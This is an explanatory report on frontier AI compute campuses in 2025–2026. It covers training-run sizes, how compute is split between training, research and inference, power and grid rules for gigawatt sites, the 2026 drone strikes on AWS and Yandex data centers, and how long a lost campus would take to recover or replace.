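By the end of May 2026, about 20 of the listed sites were large enough to train Grok 4 in 90 days. Thirteen could have repeated GPT-4.5's training run in that time, even if the highest estimate of its size is right.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the strongest model. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, scored 149. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI built the December 2024 preview of o3 on GPT-4o or its smaller version, and that reinforcement learning added at most 30 percent to the original model's training compute. Epoch's highest figures imply about 6.5 × 10^25 operations for o3, less than the lowest figure for GPT-4.5. The comparison is loose because the version of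 o3 that Anthropic scored may have had more training than the preview, and the scores come from tests with different settings.

### Why the chips for one run stand together

A run that needs 20,000 or 100,000 H100e could in principle use chips scattered over several cities. Developers have traditionally kept them together because of how synchronous training, the standard method, works. Each step goes like this:

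1. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch.
2. Each group calculates how every number in the model should change.
3. The groups exchange these corrections and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average to its copy and starts the next step.

No group can start the next step until it has the average, so one slow connection delays every chip in the run.

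For example, if a model consists of a trillion numbers and each correction takes up two bytes, every step produces two terabytes of corrections. Two sites joined by a one-terabit-per-second line would need 16 seconds to swap them. If the calculations in each step took ten seconds and didn't overlap with the transfer, the chips would be idle about 60 percent of the time. Inside one building, the same exchange can take well under a second because thousands of chips split the corrections and each has its own fast connections.

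Large models are also hard to train across distant sites because of how each copy is divided. A model with a trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy is spread over many chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth many times within a single step. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. One such delay per step is harmless, but a thousand would add five seconds. Developers therefore keep the chips that share a copy in the same rack or close to it, even when a training run spans several buildings. With newer training methods, sites exchange corrections much less often, which could let distant sites share a run.

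### What the rest of the compute does

Final training runs, which produce the released models, account for a small part of what AI companies spend on compute. The best-studied case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year, and recorded another $1 billion as one year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch AI used these reports and assumed that the cost was spread over two years, which puts the full research bill at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute spending, including training, at $5 billion.

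It then estimated the cost of the final runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and the company's other models of the period. They came to about $500 million, so OpenAI's compute spending divided roughly like this:

| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

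The "other R&D" includes generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The two-year assumption has only a small effect on the result. If the research bill was only $1 billion, final runs were 12 percent of R&D spending instead of about 10 percent.

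Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute, and Z.ai spent $216 million. All these shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because engineers keep the chips busier during them than during experiments.

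There is less evidence about how much compute frontier developers have used for final training runs since 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which doesn't break down the R&D figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, R&D work done by AI used about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work used about 6 percent, but neither figure shows how much went to final runs.

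Rental prices give a rough idea of how much of a developer's computing budget a training run takes. At 30 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 47 million H100-hours, which costs $70 million to $140 million at Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. One such run would be about 1 percent of that, or perhaps 3 percent with 16-bit arithmetic.

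### Why companies still want giant campuses

Much of the work at a giant campus could run elsewhere. Most experiments need far fewer chips than a final run, and experiments running in parallel don't have to exchange data. Serving users is even easier to divide, because each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model. For this work, the advantage of a large campus is that the company can switch chips between uses without moving data or staff.

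Reinforcement learning falls in between. Some chips generate attempts at tasks, and others use the scored attempts to update the model. The first group needs a fresh copy of the model from time to time but doesn't have to take part in every exchange of corrections, so it can tolerate a slower connection. This kind of work is likely to grow. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading developer will eventually use 20 percent of its compute to generate training data and 35 percent for experiments, with smaller shares for training runs and serving customers.

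Speed is a better reason to have many chips in one place. At 30 percent utilization, a run the size of Grok 4's takes 97 days on 100,000 H100e but 20 days on 500,000. A company that finishes sooner can release its model earlier, and it loses weeks instead of months if the run goes wrong.

Future models could require the largest campuses. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. GPT-5 did not follow that pattern, but Epoch AI argued that larger runs could return, because companies were adding compute faster than they were enlarging their runs. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 650,000 H100e at one site. Only the five largest campuses had that much at the end of November 2026, but Google's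 Pryor campus, with 637,000, would need only two more days. With 8-bit arithmetic, half the capacity would be enough.

Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 cut it to about a third. If that is right, a developer with those methods could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, which 43,300 H100e could complete in 90 days even in 16-bit arithmetic. The strongest new models may soon need one of the five largest campuses, while a developer could reproduce the previous year's models at dozens of smaller sites. That would make it harder to oversee AI by inspecting only the largest campuses.

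## Why can so few places host a gigawatt campus?

Few places can supply a gigawatt of electricity as fast as a developer can put up the buildings. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while a grid connection, a power plant or a large transformer can take longer. At the end of November 2026, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had more than a gigawatt of IT power. Developers plan at least three and perhaps as many as eight more such campuses by the end of 2028, which suggests that much of the scarcity is temporary.

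### What a site needs

Land is a minor obstacle because it makes up so little of a campus's cost. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has about 2,250 acres (nine square kilometers). Even at $100,000 an acre, a high price for farmland, that much land would cost $225 million. A one-gigawatt campus costs $38 billion at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt of IT power, so the land would be 0.6 percent of the total.

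The parcel also has to be close to a strong transmission line or a large gas pipeline. Gas turbines running at 40 percent efficiency burn about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce one gigawatt, more than a local distribution pipe can carry. Epoch AI notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South. Of the 99 sites Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas, seven each are in Ohio and Virginia, and four each are in Nebraska and Iowa.

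A developer that wants grid power then applies for interconnection. The utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, decides what it must build, and signs an agreement on who pays. In 2024, Dominion Energy told developers in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years. Developers often apply in several places at once and build in only one, which lengthens the queues and makes demand look larger than it is.

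Generating power on site avoids some of the wait for a grid connection, but gas turbines also have long waits. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it had sold out through 2028. Campuses that use grid power and those that generate their own both need transformers to change the voltage. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. A developer that orders a transformer on the day it buys the land could therefore finish the buildings before the transformer arrives.

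Cooling a gigawatt campus takes either a lot of water or extra electricity. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 36 million liters a day. Dry coolers blow outside air over sealed pipes and use almost no water, but they need more power for fans and, on hot days, chillers. If dry cooling adds 0.1 to the PUE of a campus with one gigawatt of IT power, the developer has to find another 100 MW.

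Taxes can matter more than the price of land. A 6 percent sales tax on the $26 billion of servers and network equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would be about $1.6 billion. Companies would owe more sales tax every few years when they replace the chips. Many states exempt data centers from this tax. Louisiana passed its exemption in 2024, the year Meta chose the state for Hyperion.

### Five ways to power a campus

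Developers have dealt with the power shortage in different ways. The table gives the terms that companies first announced or regulators first approved, and some projects have grown since.

| Campus | Source of power | MW | Who pays | Who loses if the campus closes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | The utility Entergy builds three gas plants | 2,262 | Meta, for 15 years | Meta during the contract, Entergy's other customers after it | August 2025 |
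| Prometheus, Ohio | The pipeline company Williams builds two gas plants for the site | 400 | Meta, for 10 years | Meta during the contract, Williams after it | 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | A joint venture runs gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi | About 900 | SpaceXAI, which rents the turbines | The venture's owners, SpaceXAI and Solaris, who could move the turbines | 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | The Texas grid, with a gas plant on site | About 1,200, of which 360 on site | Oracle, through a 15-year lease | Oracle, the developer Crusoe and its lenders | 2024–2025 |
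| Amazon's Pennsylvania sites | Talen sells power from its Susquehanna nuclear plant | 1,920 | Amazon, until 2042 | Talen, which could sell the power to others | June 2025 |

The Hyperion deal puts the public at the most financial risk. Gas plants usually run for 30 years or more, so Entergy's other customers could be left paying for plants that Meta no longer needs. They also share the cost of a transmission line of about $550 million. Entergy argues that Meta's payments lower everyone's bills in the meantime, and that a growing state will use the plants.

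On-site power costs more than power from a utility's plants. Entergy, a utility, expected to spend $3.2 billion on its three plants, or $1.4 billion per gigawatt. Williams expected to spend $1.6 billion on 400 MW of on-site power, or $4 billion per gigawatt. A campus with one gigawatt of IT power and 20 percent overhead needs 1.2 GW, which would cost $1.7 billion at Entergy's cost per gigawatt and $4.8 billion at Williams's.

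The $3.1 billion difference is only 8 percent of the campus's cost. If $26 billion of servers and networks lose their value evenly over five years, a year of waiting for power costs $5.2 billion. A company that already has its chips would do better to pay the higher price than to leave them idle for a year, even before counting lost revenue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are now for multi-gigawatt campuses that would build and run their own off-grid power.

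### Rules for large customers

Utilities and states have begun to write special rules for customers of this size, including large-load tariffs. These tariffs set prices and contract terms, usually with a long commitment, a minimum payment and a fee for leaving early. They are spreading as states take a more active role, according to *Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive.

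Ohio has one of the strictest payment rules for data centers that reserve power. Since July 2025, new data centers above 25 MW in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio, which includes New Albany, have had to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. Requests to the utility fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW once developers had to commit money to them.

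Texas, the state with the most large AI sites, passed a law in June 2025 that covers new electricity customers that need 75 MW or more. They must pay for their grid studies, disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, and install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

### The shortage in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from Illinois to New Jersey. New Carlisle and Prometheus are in its territory. Each year it holds a capacity auction, in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and some customers promise to use less power that year if needed.

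PJM's last two capacity auctions secured less power than it needs for reliability. The shortfall was 6.6 GW for the year starting in June 2027, according to a June 2026 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026), and about 6.8 GW for the following year, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Four campuses the size of Colossus 2 could draw roughly that much if cooling and other overhead add 40 percent to their IT power.

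PJM's latest capacity auction reached the maximum price allowed, but the reserve shortfall still grew (Ethan Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Utility Dive, 2026). The market monitor found that data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Utilities pass these charges on to households and other businesses, including people who may not have wanted data centers nearby.

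PJM has tried three remedies. The first is a faster queue for power plants. PJM can now consider up to ten expedited requests a year from large new or expanded plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026).

PJM also wants to hold a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity and charge the cost to the large customers whose demand it blames for the shortfall. It expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the plan on September 29. Howland (2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*) calls the approval partial and says FERC objected to how PJM would divide the costs. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase. It filed an amended plan on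 October 29 and now hopes to start on March 1, 2027.

The third remedy would have pressed data centers to bring their own generation by letting PJM cut power to large customers that had no new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected this on October 9, along with most of PJM's other proposals for connecting large loads. It said the plan intruded on the authority of the states and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A developer in PJM may still choose to bring its own power, as Meta did in Ohio, to avoid waiting for the grid.

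### Federal action on large loads

Data centers beside power plants were the first large loads to bring FERC into the dispute. Amazon's nuclear deal with Talen began as a plan to take power directly from the Susquehanna plant. FERC blocked an expansion of that connection in November 2024, and the companies later agreed to send the power through the grid.

In February 2025, FERC ordered PJM to justify its rules for such arrangements. On December 18, FERC found the rules unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear and consistent terms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). PJM had also let customers subtract unlimited behind-the-meter generation from the load on which they pay transmission charges. FERC has since accepted a limit of 50 MW per location, according to National Law Review, so a gigawatt campus could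 subtract at most a twentieth of its load.

The wider effort began in October 2025, when the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads throughout the country. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules or propose new ones. The orders cover five subjects:

- how operators study requests from large loads
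- who pays for new transmission
- how to treat generation beside or behind the meter of a data center
- what service to offer customers that can reduce their demand
- how to study power plants built near the loads they serve

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of at least 50 MW. According to the law firm White & Case, the definition applies to connections above 69 kilovolts. A gigawatt campus is at least 20 times the 50 MW threshold, so FERC's rules would also cover much smaller data centers and many factories.

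*Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026), presented in August, describes PJM's draft answer, which would offer both firm and non-firm service. A customer with firm service can expect power at all times except in emergencies. A customer with non-firm service accepts cuts when the grid is short of capacity, and the operator may be able to connect it before finishing every upgrade. FERC has already approved a non-firm service for large loads at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains.

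The major grid operators filed proposals with FERC on November 16 to change how large loads connect to the grid. PJM would study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. The proposals still need FERC's acceptance, and even a one-year study wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers.

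The orders also leave out much of the country. Bracewell (2026), another law firm, notes that FERC took no action outside the six operators' regions. Of the world's five largest campuses, only New Carlisle and Prometheus are inside those regions. The other three therefore got their power under other rules. Colossus 2 is in the territory of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, Fairwater Atlanta is in Georgia Power's, and Abilene is on the separate Texas grid.

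### Local refusal

Local officials can still turn away a developer that has land and power. Some local governments have passed moratoria, which stop new approvals for a fixed period while officials write rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project.

A project refused in one place can move to another, sometimes nearby. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a large data center, the developer went ahead under the county's authority and switched to a cooling system that uses little water. Refusals matter more if they spread to the few places with a strong power line or gas pipeline, or if states start to pass similar rules.

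### Gigawatt campuses through 2028

Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Cleanview, a company that tracks US data centers through public records, ranks campuses by their power at full build-out, whenever that comes. The five largest projects on Epoch AI's list are also on Cleanview's:

| Campus | IT power by 2028, Epoch AI (MW) | Full build-out, Cleanview (MW) |
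|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2,401 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 | 2,202 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2,450 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 6,500 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2,844 |

Cooling and other overhead may explain part of the difference between Cleanview's figures and Epoch AI's. Cleanview's figure for New Mexico is exactly 1.4 times Epoch AI's, which is the overhead ratio Epoch AI assumes for sites that hyperscalers don't run. Overhead can't explain the difference for Hyperion, where Cleanview must be counting later phases. The ten largest campuses Cleanview counts total 30 GW, but Hyperion and a Texas project called Nexus Hubbard make up 43 percent of that.

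Five other sites might reach a gigawatt. In Epoch AI's June projections, Google's campus at Goodnight, Texas, and OpenAI's in the United Arab Emirates each reach 2 million H100e by the start of 2028. That would take about 0.9 to 1.4 GW, depending on the chips. Cedar Rapids, at its reduced size of 2.3 million H100e, would need 1.0 to 1.6 GW. Google's Fort Wayne campus in Indiana and Microsoft's expansion at Abilene are smaller and would reach a gigawatt only with less efficient chips. The world could have five to ten gigawatt campuses by the end of 2028, up from two.

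All but one of the ten would be in the United States. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) counted 23.1 GW of data centers of all kinds under construction in September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the United States. Sites in the Americas averaged 55 MW, compared with about 11 MW elsewhere. Other regions have many projects, but few on this scale.

Forecasts for individual campuses have often been too optimistic. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year. By the end of November, three of the five largest had reached a gigawatt including cooling and other overhead, but only two had reached it in IT power alone. Prometheus was supposed to have 1 million H100e by October 1 but had about 770,000 two months later. Colossus 2, however, had a third more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI had projected for July.

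The shortage in PJM may also be smaller than it seemed. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, the backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. If the utilities are right, much of the missing capacity was for data centers that nobody was going to build there soon. But some developers may have given up on PJM because they couldn't get power, in which case the shortage partly caused the lower forecasts.

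Power is more likely to limit the size of the largest campus than the number of large ones. If the record for IT power kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4,300 MW by late spring 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that time, would have little more than half that, which implies that the record would double about every 21 months. A project that has not yet broken ground could still surpass Fairwater, but its developer would need to secure several gigawatts of turbines or grid power almost immediately. Without such a project, developers will have several campuses of around two gigawatts in 2028, with none far ahead of the rest.

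## What did the 2026 attacks on data centers show?

Drones put several data centers out of service for weeks or months in 2026, and most of the affected cloud customers recovered by moving to other sites. Iran struck Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf in March, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers in the fall. None of these sites was a frontier training campus. A developer that lost a training campus could restore its models from copies but would have trouble finding several hundred thousand spare chips.

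### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that firefighting caused water damage in some places (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

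AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep the region running. Two of the UAE region's three zones went down. Storage, database and computing services failed, which disrupted many of the businesses that relied on them. The delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several large UAE banks reported problems. Amazon advised customers to restore their work from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media.

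Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS runs US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. One Air Force contractor said the military keeps its classified cloud work in the United States, but the strikes may have affected contractors' data. A commercial data center can become a military target because of a few of its customers, and the other customers may not know who they are.

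Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that on September 15 Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services can withstand. Customers could therefore lose data even if they had spread it across Bahrain's zones. In March, Bahrain had seemed to lose only one zone, to a power fault. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions. Six months after the strikes, it was still replacing equipment and could not say when full service would return.

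In April, the Revolutionary Guards threatened a much larger site in a video that used satellite imagery of Stargate UAE, the campus planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The original plan covered ten square miles, nearly three times the area of Meta's Hyperion site, though the project is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026). In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

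### Russia and Ukraine

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, and one strike cut off fixed-line internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Moscow claimed the data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine carried out its own strikes two weeks later, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said they were a response in kind.

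Ukraine's main target was Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, a cloud business, taxis and a payment service, and also develops AI models. There had been no confirmed major Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian data center before, according to Reuters' *Drones Strike Yandex Data Centre in 1st Major Russian Hub Attack* (2026). Within four days, drones hit three of the company's six data centers:

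| Date | Site | Immediate result | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire, full shutdown | Two |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules out of service | None reported |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Full shutdown | One |

The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 MW, roughly as much as one of the eight buildings at Abilene. Their loss disrupted email, payments, taxis and food deliveries across Russia. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also reports that glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes had problems and that people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

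Yandex had less backup capacity after each strike. After the first, it recommended that cloud customers use its other zones. It had moved work out of Sasovo but warned that it might have little room for anything new (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the third, it advised customers not to rely only on switching between its own zones. Russian state media reported that Yandex had arranged for three competitors to help customers move.

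The following week, drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that a server farm owned by the social network VKontakte was also hit, and that experts thought repairs could take months or years.

By November 10, Yandex had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and said the rest could not be recovered. The lost data could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex also restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its file storage service, as Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported on December 2. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant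 that replacing the equipment would take about six months.

It is less clear whether the strikes damaged the AI hardware. On October 15, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three supercomputers, and that cleaning them could take months and replacing their Nvidia chips years. The Council on Foreign Relations article also suggested that the chips would be hard to replace, because they are Nvidia A100s, a US-designed model that Russia cannot easily buy. But according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), Yandex said on October 26 that all three were unharmed. The company said it had moved them to safer locations and planned to use them for training again once they were back online.

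This account comes from Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. If it is accurate, the strikes closed two sites without destroying the AI chips inside, and early estimates of the damage to Russian AI were much too high.

### What a developer would lose with a campus

A developer can easily protect its models by keeping copies in another city. During a training run, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume. For a model of a trillion numbers, a full checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes, because it includes the model and records of recent corrections to it. A one-terabit-per-second line could copy that to another city in about two minutes. A developer that did this every few hours would lose only a few hours of training if the campus shut down. The finished model takes up only about two terabytes.

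The computing capacity is much harder to replace. Amazon's and Yandex's cloud customers mostly needed ordinary servers, which other regions and companies could offer. A developer that lost New Carlisle would need another 818,000 H100e, and the only larger sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, are already used by other companies. It could rent smaller amounts in many places, but AI capacity is scarce, and Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce.

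Losing a campus could reduce a developer's research compute by a much larger percentage than its total compute. About 60 percent of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and development and 40 percent to inference. Suppose its chips were divided the same way and it could use any of them for either purpose. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic had lost the campus and kept serving all its users, its research compute would have fallen from 60 percent of the original total to 20 percent, a cut of two-thirds. With New Carlisle's share now at perhaps a fifth, the same calculation gives a cut of about a third. SpaceXAI would be in a worse position if it lost Colossus 2, because most of the compute it hasn't rented out is there.

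Yandex could move its supercomputers because they are small. When they entered the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s together, equal to roughly 1,200 H100e. Machines that size need only a few megawatts. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much computing capacity, and its owner would need a gigawatt of power at a new site to run the chips there.

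Money would probably not be the main obstacle to rebuilding. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, replacing all of New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion, less than a fifth of the $220 billion that Amazon has committed to capital spending in 2026. An American company could also buy chips that Russia can't. But it would have to wait for servers and electrical equipment like other buyers, while its competitors kept training. The Gulf and Russian cases give only a rough idea of how long rebuilding might take, because both owners were repairing much smaller sites in countries at war.

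### How well can anyone protect a large site?

Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that data centers are vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those for frontier AI can be far larger. Most stand above ground, where they are hard to hide, and unlike bombers, they cannot move when a threat appears. Martin expects the Gulf to remain risky for them even after the war with Iran ends.

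The argument about fixed locations is strongest for training campuses, because so few places have enough power to host one. The evidence is mixed on whether damage to one part of a site disables the rest. In the Gulf, buildings lost power and took in water in addition to the damage from direct hits. In Kaluga, Yandex lost several modules but kept part of the site working. A campus with many separate buildings might also keep some of them working, although a training run that spanned the whole site would have to stop and restart on fewer chips.

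Size can also help the defender. Colossus 2 represents about $47 billion of investment at Epoch AI's rate, so its owner or a government could justify spending far more to protect it than to protect any one of a hundred smaller sites. But air defense doesn't guarantee safety, as drones reached Amazon's buildings in March even though the UAE already had US-made Patriot and THAAD missile defenses. In Russia, the digital development minister began discussing protection for Yandex's sites with the Defense Ministry only after the strikes had started. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) urged policymakers in November to consider the physical protection of data centers.

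Insurance can repay an owner for the building and equipment, but it can't supply replacement chips. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners in the Gulf need separate cover, and Martin notes that its cost has risen. If a policy cost 1 percent of a site's value each year, the owner of a gigawatt campus would pay $380 million annually. Yandex instead shifted some of the risk to its customers by changing its terms of service, the day after the second strike, to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

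Companies have nevertheless kept investing in places under threat. Amazon is replacing its equipment in both Gulf countries. In June, after the strikes and the threat to Stargate UAE, Epoch AI still projected that the campus would reach 2 million H100e by the start of 2028. Ukraine also plans to add AI capacity during the war. Reuters' *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (2026) reports that the telecom company Kyivstar signed a preliminary agreement with the government in June. An opinion piece published by Interfax-Ukraine argues that Ukrainian data centers have proved themselves in daily wartime conditions that the big cloud companies had never faced.

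These examples are weak evidence that a giant campus could survive a war. The first phase of the Kyivstar project would need at least 3 to 5 MW, less than half a percent of Colossus 2's IT power, and Kyivstar hasn't built it yet. Vodafone plans an underground data center in Ukraine, which could offer better protection from debris, blast waves and nearby fires, according to Komersant's *Vodafone Will Build a Tier III Underground Data Center in Ukraine*. But underground sites need more complex ventilation, drainage and fire suppression. These would be far harder to provide for a gigawatt campus, which would have to bring a gigawatt of heat to the surface.

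## How exposed are US campuses to sabotage, storms and grid faults?

US campuses are most likely to suffer short interruptions, which set a training run back by minutes or hours. Outages of several days are less common, though Texas has had two winter emergencies since 2010 of the kind that could cause one. The destruction of much of a campus is the least likely loss but would be by far the worst, because replacing the equipment could take from several months to more than two years.

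### How a training run survives an interruption

Large training runs often stop unexpectedly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, because it could restart from checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the run. After a failure, the operator's software replaces the faulty machine with a spare, loads the last checkpoint onto the chips and repeats the training steps done since that checkpoint.

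Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

Time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint pauses the run for half a minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between checkpoints is about 14 minutes. The run then spends just under 4 percent of its time saving and about as much repeating lost work. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and saving and repeating work would take up 18 percent of its time. Developers can reduce this by copying checkpoints to storage while the chips keep working.

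A power cut across a whole campus sets a training run back little more than a failed chip does, if power returns soon and the checkpoint survives. The main cost is idle equipment, about $14 million a day for a gigawatt campus if its servers and networks last five years.

A developer would lose far more from months without the chips than from losing any single run. At 30 percent utilization, New Carlisle could complete about 150 runs of 10^26 operations each in a year.

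### How long replacement would take

The recent growth of the largest campuses gives a rough idea of how fast a company could replace one. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026. The last column shows how long each campus would take to install New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e at its own pace.

| Campus | H100e added in 11 months | Added per month | Months to install 818,000 H100e |
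|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,195,000 | 109,000 | 7.5 |
| Stargate Abilene | 769,000 | 70,000 | 12 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 399,000 | 36,000 | 23 |
| New Carlisle | 348,000 | 32,000 | 26 |

An owner in an emergency might work faster than Amazon did at New Carlisle, where growth may have followed a planned schedule. But all four companies were expanding sites where they already had land and a power supply. If a disaster also destroyed the buildings, the owner would start with much less than those companies had, and new transformers could take longer to arrive than the buildings would take to rebuild. Owners and utilities can shorten the wait by keeping spare transformers.

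Losing one building would be much easier to recover from. At the rates in the table, a company could install 127,000 H100e, the capacity of one building at Abilene, in one to four months.

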